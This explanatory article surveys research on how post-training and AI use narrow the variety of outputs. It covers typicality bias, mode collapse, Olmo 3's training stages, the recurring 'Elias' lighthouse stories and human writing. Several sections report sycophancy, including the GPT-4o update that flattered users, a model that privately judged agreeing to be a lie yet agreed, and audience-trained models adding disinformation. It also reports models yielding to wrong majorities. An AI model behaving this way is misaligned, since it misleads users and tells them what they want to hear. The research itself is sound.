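When α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, γ is 6. If a base model then tells one of two equally good jokes 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the trained model tells the first 92 per cent of the time. The bias acts as a tie-breaker, so it matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers.

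The HelpSteer estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than they are for any particular value of γ. Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. They also matched answers only on correctness, so some typical answers may have seemed more helpful because they were clearer or better organised. Besides accuracy and typicality, raters may also reward answers that agree with them, which can produce sycophancy.

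### Narrowing without raters' tastes

Many developers now finish training language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Training this way can still make a model's answers less varied.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard view that the narrowing comes from the type of divergence each training method minimises. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for missing any common kind of example, so it encourages broad coverage. Reinforcement learning only requires the model to put probability on some answers with high rewards, so the model can settle on one kind.

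GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this is too simple, because the ideal model that training aims for is often already concentrated on a few answers. One reason is that small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If β is 0.001, their example of a low setting, a reward advantage of just 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 22,000.

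The other reason applies even when rewards are equal. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A in 40 per cent of its attempts, by method B in 9 per cent and by method C in 1 per cent, and fails in the rest. With a reward of 1 for any correct solution and β at 0.1, the best possible model almost never fails. It uses A about 80 per cent of the time, B 18 per cent and C 2 per cent. A is still 40 times as common as C, and lowering β further would not change that ratio.

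In this example, the correct solutions stay as varied as before because their proportions don't change. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how they can become less varied in practice. Training rewards only the solutions that the model produces. In 16 attempts at the problem, the model is almost certain to use method A at least once, but has only about a 15 per cent chance of using C. If C never appears, it earns no reward, and training reduces its probability as though it were a mistake. Gai and colleagues prove that this selection bias favours the correct solutions that were most likely to begin with. Those solutions also gain the most probability. Even if the model finds all three methods, A rises by 40 percentage points and C by one.

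### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

These results show how training could reduce variety, but not which stage reduces it most in a real model. Olmo 3 makes this easier to study because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

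The versions belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
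|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct lines end with similar diversity but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data. The example answers for Think came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including three versions of GPT.

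Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model, so its figure of −38 combines a fall of 62 points with a recovery of 24. The further fine-tuning, on broader data, made the model's output more varied. But the two datasets differed in other ways, such as whether the examples contained reasoning, so the comparison does not prove that the number of sources was responsible.

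Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a theoretical reason to think that the variety of a model's answers depends on the examples used to fine-tune it. They measure how often two answers to the same prompt match, and prove that a model's match rate must approach that of its examples as the model learns to imitate them more closely. Fine-tuning on enough varied examples should therefore produce varied answers.

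Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers. One study trained four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some of the models initially wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and fine-tuning made their programs more alike.

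DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little diversity left by then. When a model's answers are already similar, the preferred and rejected answers differ less, so training on them changes the model less. Earlier studies variously attributed the loss of diversity to fine-tuning, DPO and the reward stage, perhaps partly because their models had lost different amounts of it beforehand.

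RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but it was much less capable. On a set of school mathematics problems, its versions got 50 to 61 per cent right at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. How much variety it kept depended on the reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while the version rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent. RL-Zero is mostly evidence about rewards of this kind, and weaker evidence about reinforcement learning from human ratings.

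Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, to test whether this habit made their answers similar. The models made more mistakes, but their answers were hardly more varied, except in stories, where variety rose slightly. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their answers.

### Removing errors or removing alternatives?

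A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers. Suppose a base model answers a mathematics question 16 times. It gives four correct solutions by one method, four by another, and eight different errors. After training, the model gives 16 correct solutions, all by the first method. Much of the lost variety consisted of errors, but the second correct method has also disappeared.

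To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, on six tasks where software could check the answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the lost diversity remained, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. The share that remained, which was real narrowing, was 38 per cent on another set of programming problems, between 57 and 64 per cent for mathematics, and 83 per cent for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

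Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, which is one way to improve accuracy. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve because it was already right 93 per cent of the time, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical. On questions designed to test common misconceptions, the method made every model less accurate, because the models' answers tended to converge on the misconception.

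Stories and questions about values have no correct answer to check against. On a set of contested questions called PRISM, the Think line lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity. Stories also became much more alike, but an AI judge preferred those by the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, has also been post-trained and may favour typical text as a result, but this probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap. On these tasks, training seems to have improved the typical answer while removing many of the alternatives.

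### Was the convergence there from the start?

Fine-tuning might reduce variety by teaching a model new habits, or by bringing out preferences that the base model already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the second explanation. It found that answers to the 100 test queries from Infinity-Chat were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning in both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another openly published family. DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more similar.

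They then fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model used one comparison for each topic more often than any other. It could not have copied these comparisons from the fine-tuning examples, so they probably came from the base model.

In further tests, the researchers added one metaphor on each topic to the training examples. When they added the metaphor the model already used most, it appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers, depending on the topic, compared with only 1 to 12 per cent when they added the sixth most common. They also tried unlikely food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, but the model did not adopt any of them. A model trained on the sandwich metaphor still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

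Fine-tuning can introduce a new favourite, but this takes more examples than strengthening an old one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared favourite but not introduce one. However, their model learned an unlikely metaphor about time when they repeated it five to seven times, although the copies made up less than 1 per cent of the examples.

They also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. When they asked Llama 3.1's base model to complete a metaphor about time, it gave comparisons as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put the words "Sure! Happy to help" before the same request, 87 per cent of its answers compared time to a river. With this opening, the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared time to a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of their answers respectively.

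This suggests one way to explain why chatbots' output is less varied than that of base models. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, from poets to people on forums, and a request that doesn't specify a writer leaves open which kind should answer. A helpful assistant is one particular kind of writer, and the model may predict that it will use familiar comparisons. Post-training would then narrow the model's output partly by fixing which kind of writer it imitates.

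Recent base models may have learned from web pages that contain chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the other models. If so, some of what looks like a natural preference may come from the post-training of earlier models. The experiments also covered only five metaphor topics, and the fine-tuning used one model and about a thousand examples, far fewer than developers use for a chatbot.

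### Elias and the lighthouse

The idea that base models already contain a chatbot's most common outputs is harder to defend for stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, without giving a subject. Of the 20,000 stories, 51 per cent mentioned a lighthouse and 26.5 per cent had a character called Elias. 88 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker".

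"Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so the models were not simply reproducing what is common in human writing. The name was also rare in the text used to train the Olmo 3 base model. The 11 words were more common in the stories used to post-train Olmo 3, but even there, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them.

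Their share rose from 3 per cent of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning to 8 per cent for DPO and 11 per cent for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that the later stages favoured such stories. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, so the figures do not show whether these words were rarer in the rejected answers.

Hamilton and Mimno found post-training stories that contain the words, but they did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether Elias disappeared. A later paper, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), therefore goes further than the evidence when it describes their work as tracing the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno also say the number of stories containing the words cannot explain how common the pattern became. Many of the other stories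 were fan fiction or contained adult material, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, which leaves harmless stories about lighthouse keepers.

The findings on metaphors and stories may be compatible. A lighthouse keeper is an unusual but plausible subject, unlike time as a sandwich, and Olmo 3 was trained on thousands of stories with the recurring words, not just one. Preliminary analysis of the metaphor experiments also suggested that a comparison's frequency in the original training text does not by itself predict whether it will become a favourite. One could test this by giving the Olmo 3 base model an assistant's opening line and asking it for a story. If Elias appeared, he was probably already a latent preference, and if he didn't, post-training would be the more likely source.

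### Why do different companies' models agree?

Making a model give its most common answer more often makes it more like another model only if both have the same most common answer. Suppose two base models most often compare time to a river, one in 40 per cent of its answers and the other in 50 per cent, and each splits the rest among several less common comparisons. If post-training raises both figures to 90 per cent, the chance that both models give that answer rises from 20 to 81 per cent. But if one base model most often compares time to a river and the other to a thief, raising each model's most common answer to 90 per cent will make their answers less alike.

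Similar training text could lead separate models to favour the same metaphors, since most developers draw heavily on the public web. Fortier and colleagues tested base models from three organisations. Llama, Olmo and Qwen all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but Llama preferred to compare nostalgia to a time machine, Olmo to a blanket and Qwen to a ghost. The researchers did not analyse the models' original training text, so its role is a plausible inference.

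Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. This is documented for Olmo 3, whose training examples came from models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and it is an obvious reason for Olmo 3 to resemble them. Jiang and colleagues raised the possibility that commercial models resemble one another for a similar reason, but this has not been confirmed.

Companies may also share preference data. Hamilton and Mimno think all four models they tested probably learned from the preference data in which they found the recurring words, but they could inspect the data only for Olmo 3.

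Companies that train on separate data may still employ raters with similar tastes. If raters everywhere prefer familiar text, and base models have learned to treat similar text as typical, each company's training could push its model towards the same answers. This follows from the theory of typicality bias, but it is conjecture. Testing it would require models that differ only in who rated their answers.

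Post-training can also make companies' models less alike. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured how often models used em dashes when told not to. GPT-4.1 still used about 9 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 about 5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama used none. The paper suggests that the original training text gives models the tendency, and that each company's post-training determines its strength. The later GPT-5.4 used only 0.29 per 1,000 words, so developers can apparently remove such a habit. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found that recurring names differed between models and languages. However, models that differ in punctuation and names can still tell much the same story.

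## Do AI systems give in to approval and to majorities?

If raters prefer familiar text, training on their ratings can push a model towards giving everyone the same answers. If they also prefer answers that agree with the user, the model may learn sycophancy and conform to what each user already believes.

### How ratings reward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the problem to raters' choices. If raters tend to prefer answers that endorse a user's mistake, those answers earn a higher reward than answers that correct it, and preference optimisation then amplifies the difference.

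Suppose that before training, a model endorses a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, and that β, the penalty setting described earlier, is 0.1. If endorsements score 0.1 higher than corrections, the ideal trained model endorses the belief 40 per cent of the time. If corrections score 0.1 higher, the figure falls to 8 per cent. A model that never endorsed the belief before training still never endorses it afterwards.

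Strong optimisation can make a model more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief, even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth scores 1, for an average of 0.1. With β at 1, the rate of endorsement falls slightly, from 20 to 19 per cent. Lowering β to 0.1 strengthens the optimisation and makes the rare high-scoring endorsements much more likely, so the model endorses the belief about 99 per cent of the time.

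Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour sycophancy. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

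Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on such clicks. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

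OpenAI believes that the thumbs-up data and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved things such as memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data, so the episode is only suggestive evidence that user ratings cause sycophancy.

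Users' approval also helped the update pass its tests. The small group who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, which a trial that measures whether people like a model will not catch.

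### How often models give in

Estimates of sycophancy vary widely, partly because researchers define the term differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several definitions, including agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in a personal conflict and supporting the user's political views.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models hold a correct position. Another AI model played a mistaken user who never accepted a correction and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. Of the 200 opening questions, 100 contained a false assumption and 100 a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model had failed by the 5th and the 25th turn, nearly always by coming to endorse the user's view:

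| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions where the model did not state the correct position even in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its own result. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the figures for later turns describe extreme pressure.

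Models often appear to give in without being persuaded. Some write out reasoning that researchers can read, and in 50 to 89 per cent of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, but agreed in its reply.

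*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found lower rates with a different test. The 17 models reversed their stance on between 5.3 per cent of topics (Gemini 3 Flash) and 55.7 per cent (Mistral-7B), and more capable models did so less often. But Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were more sycophantic, so greater capability may not reliably reduce sycophancy.

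There is little sign that AI models in general are becoming more or less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and the imbalance has not changed significantly since 2024. But *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that within Google's Gemini family, sycophancy rose in generation 2.5 and returned to its earlier level in generation 3.0.

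### Does agreement drive people apart?

Suppose 60 users hold opinion A and 40 hold opinion B. A model that tells everyone A gives one opinion, while a model that agrees with every user gives both, and the effective number of opinions is 1.96. Sycophancy could therefore preserve differences of opinion across society, but it would also confirm each person's mistakes.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in an experiment with 1,510 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions after talking for a few minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and others without a conversation.

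The chatbot was sycophantic, and about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a conversation, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking to the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would widen.

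People's choices probably converged because the chatbot supplied facts and opposing arguments as well as support. They converged more when it gave more facts or more opposing arguments. Users may also have learned to discount a chatbot's praise. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent and the convergence almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore pushed people's choices apart, but at ordinary levels the information in the conversation had a stronger effect.

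Most of these decisions were economic, and the conversations were short. Personal conflicts may be different. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this experiment compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to push back, so it does not show how using AI compares with not using it.

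The two studies also found different user preferences. Participants in the study of conflicts rated the sycophantic answers more highly and were more likely to say they would return. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-supportive chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This may be because users like flattery only up to a point.

### Writing for an audience

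A company could also train a model to win over an audience, much as creators adapt to what gets views. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages at a time.

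El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the messages that the majority preferred and, in the version described here, to predict the audience's comments. Simulated audiences preferred the trained models to the untrained originals in between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of comparisons. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each one, before and after training:

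| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

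Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one post about a bombing, the trained model raised the death toll from the reported 78 to 80. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not penalise invented details.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's social media posts, the only messages in the table that became more accurate, also won more comparisons, so success with an audience does not always require less truth. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation but won only 50.5 per cent of comparisons, hardly better than chance. El and Zou did not measure whether the messages became more alike, so their experiment is evidence that models adapt to an audience's approval, but not that this adaptation homogenises what they write.

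### Following other models

Developers increasingly have several models work together, which exposes each one to the others' answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted Asch's experiment to this situation. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answered each question alone, and then again after six other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

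The largest models from five families abandoned an average of 23.5 per cent of the correct answers they had given when tested alone. The rate was 10 per cent for Llama 3.1, 24 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for Gemma 2. One small Qwen2 model abandoned 95 per cent. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

The other agents' record also mattered. When the agents had answered earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer, the five large models followed them on 31.3 per cent of the questions the models had answered correctly alone. When the agents had answered earlier questions wrongly and then gave the right answer, the models got 47.2 per cent of such questions wrong. Weng and colleagues count this second result as conformity too, but the models were moving away from the group's answer, apparently because the group had been wrong before.

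Asking Llama 3 to check its answers raised the share of questions on which it kept its correct answer regardless of the group's record, from 28.6 to 68.5 per cent. But the same request made Qwen2 more likely to follow a wrong answer from agents that had previously been right.

### Conformity or sensible updating?

A model that changes its answer after seeing six others may simply be treating them as evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model working alone is right 70 per cent of the time. Six other models are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If all six disagree with the first model, the odds that they are right are

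(0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 4.9 to 1

so the first model should switch. But if the six are copies that always make the same mistakes, their answers count as only one piece of evidence. The odds fall to (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.64 to 1, and the first model should keep its answer. Models from different companies often give the same answers, so a majority of models can be weaker evidence than it appears.

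*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that many studies measure only whether a model changes its answer after seeing the majority's. That measure cannot distinguish anything like normative influence from the use of others' answers as information. Models' own explanations don't settle which it is either. When Weng and colleagues asked models why they had gone along with the others, Llama 3 acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 in only 7 of 260.

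*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used cases where a model's private information and the public information exactly cancelled out, so neither choice was better. In an investment task, models more often followed their private information. In a legal task with greater uncertainty, they followed it less often, which might reflect something like normative influence. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

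In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), larger groups influenced the models more, but labelling the answers as coming from "experts" had the largest effect. The models faced no social penalty for disagreeing, so the paper interprets their deference as a learned habit of treating expert opinion as strong evidence. This habit can still lead a model to accept a wrong answer from anyone who claims to be an expert.

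### Conventions among AI agents

In some situations, an AI system's only task is to match others. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 AI agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

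Every group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent. This is coordination, because agents earned points by matching and no letter was more correct than another. As in the Music Lab worlds, separate groups could settle on different options, but they settled on some letters much more often than others.

These preferences could emerge from the interaction. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only the letters Q and M, they at first chose each about equally often, so testing one agent's first choice would not have revealed a bias. They nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure. But an agent that had failed first with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed in the opposite order returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. The effect of this asymmetry spread as agents met, and groups tended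 to settle on M.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

### A social network for AI agents

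Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examines its first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote about 129,000 posts and comments. Exact copies of viral templates made up 34.1 per cent of these messages, and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents over one month and found signs that they adapted to approval. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved further from the personalities in their profiles. They also adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them.

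The site as a whole did not become uniform. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content of posts soon stabilised, but individual posts remained varied. As with rival forums, members of each community can conform to one another without making the whole site more uniform. The study also measured the meaning of posts over a longer period, whereas Holtz counted exact copies in the first few days.

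Moltbook has no comparison group of agents that never saw upvotes or one another's posts, so these studies cannot establish what caused the changes. The share of the content that came from AI is also uncertain. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which analysed about 185,000 active agents, acknowledges a continuing debate about human involvement on the site.

In the simulations reported in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents discussing politics formed like-minded clusters and polarised when they chose their own contacts. When the researchers gave them random or fixed contacts, one side's opinions came to dominate the whole network.

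## Do people who use AI write and think more alike?

Language models often give different people the same answers, so people who take ideas or wording from them may become more alike without seeing one another's work. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that compare people who have access to AI with people who work alone.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

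Stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness included suitability for the audience and potential as a published book. Readers also found the AI-assisted stories better written and more enjoyable. The gains were mainly among less creative writers, whom the researchers identified beforehand by asking everyone to list ten words as different from each other as possible. Writers who did best on that test wrote highly rated stories with or without AI.

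The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5 per cent closer to the model's ideas than stories by people working alone, which suggests that the writers stayed near the ideas they received.

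Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. A writer who refuses AI ideas will probably get lower ratings and hardly affect the variety of stories. Each writer therefore has a reason to use AI, even if readers end up with a narrower range. Writers may not notice either effect, since those with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than those without it rated theirs.

### Results across experiments

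Other experiments have found the same combination of individual gain and collective loss. For example, *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which ideas people brainstormed with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas people brainstormed without it.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with AI. On average, AI made different people's work more alike, and the tendency of researchers to publish positive findings did not explain the result. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI would be higher than about 63 per cent of the scores without it. The effect is therefore real but small, and many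 people's work with AI is still less typical than the average person's work without it.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that AI's homogenising effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. People may rely more on a model's obvious suggestions when a problem has fewer sensible answers.

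*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with AI spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more judging and developing what the AI offered. This suggests how AI could make people's writing more alike. Asked about public transport, one person might remember a late bus and another a crowded train. If a model first suggests a better app to both, they may both write about apps.

This narrowing may continue after people stop using AI. In a few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed, people who had worked with a model still produced more similar work on new creative tasks afterward. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Most of the studies tested text tools, so the results may not apply to other media such as music.

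In most of this research, people remain in charge of the work and AI makes suggestions, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out. Researchers know less about what happens when AI does most of the writing and a person contributes at only one stage.

### Writing outside the laboratory

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is the largest study of everyday writing. It used more than 880,000 texts and combined an analysis of trends over time with an experiment in which models rewrote people's texts.

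To measure the trend over time, the researchers collected stories from Reddit, local news articles from Patch and summaries of computer science papers from arXiv, a site for sharing research. Most of the data ran from January 2018 to November 2024. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of each month's scores. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it falls when texts become more alike in complexity.

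Variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The science summaries were already growing more alike before then, and the release sped up that trend to nearly three times its earlier rate. Other changes over the same period could also have contributed.

Sourati and colleagues therefore checked whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later changes in variance. It did for Reddit and the science summaries, but not for Patch, perhaps because editors already hold news articles to a consistent style. The Reddit result is less reliable than it looks, because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month in a series of only 83. The AI-text detector also works best on texts that a model wrote almost entirely, so the researchers probably missed much of the lighter AI editing.

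Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 science summaries from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite or polish them. They report that this reduced the variance in the texts' complexity by 21 to 50 per cent across datasets and models, while the meaning stayed almost the same. This means a fall of about 11 to 29 per cent in a text's typical distance from the mean, because variance uses squared distances. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the science summaries and their variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

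The experiment shows that these models usually make style more uniform when they rewrite a whole text. But no writers took part, and real writers can reject a model's changes, give it their own instructions or use it for only some of their work. The time trend covers real writers but cannot prove that AI caused the change. Together, the experiment and the trend are good evidence that AI has made some kinds of writing more uniform, though not by as much as 21 to 50 per cent.

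People could also write about different things in similar styles, or express the same ideas in varied wording. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that AI makes wording more varied but ideas more alike. They tested this on the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, an admissions officer could find richer vocabulary in the essays than before but learn less about how the applicants differ.

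### Words that models favour

Researchers can also look for AI's influence by tracking the words that models overuse. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021, up to 100,000 in each language, and had it write the endings. Juzek then compared a 12-word stretch of each ending with the original. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. In 24 of the 34 languages, the overused words included verbs meaning emphasise, stress or highlight.

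Juzek then counted how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. Their use rose by an average of 15.1 per cent, while the use of words that the model and people used equally often fell by 4.5 per cent. Use of the overused words rose by 70.8 per cent in German and 25.5 per cent in English, but fell by 33.2 per cent in Persian.

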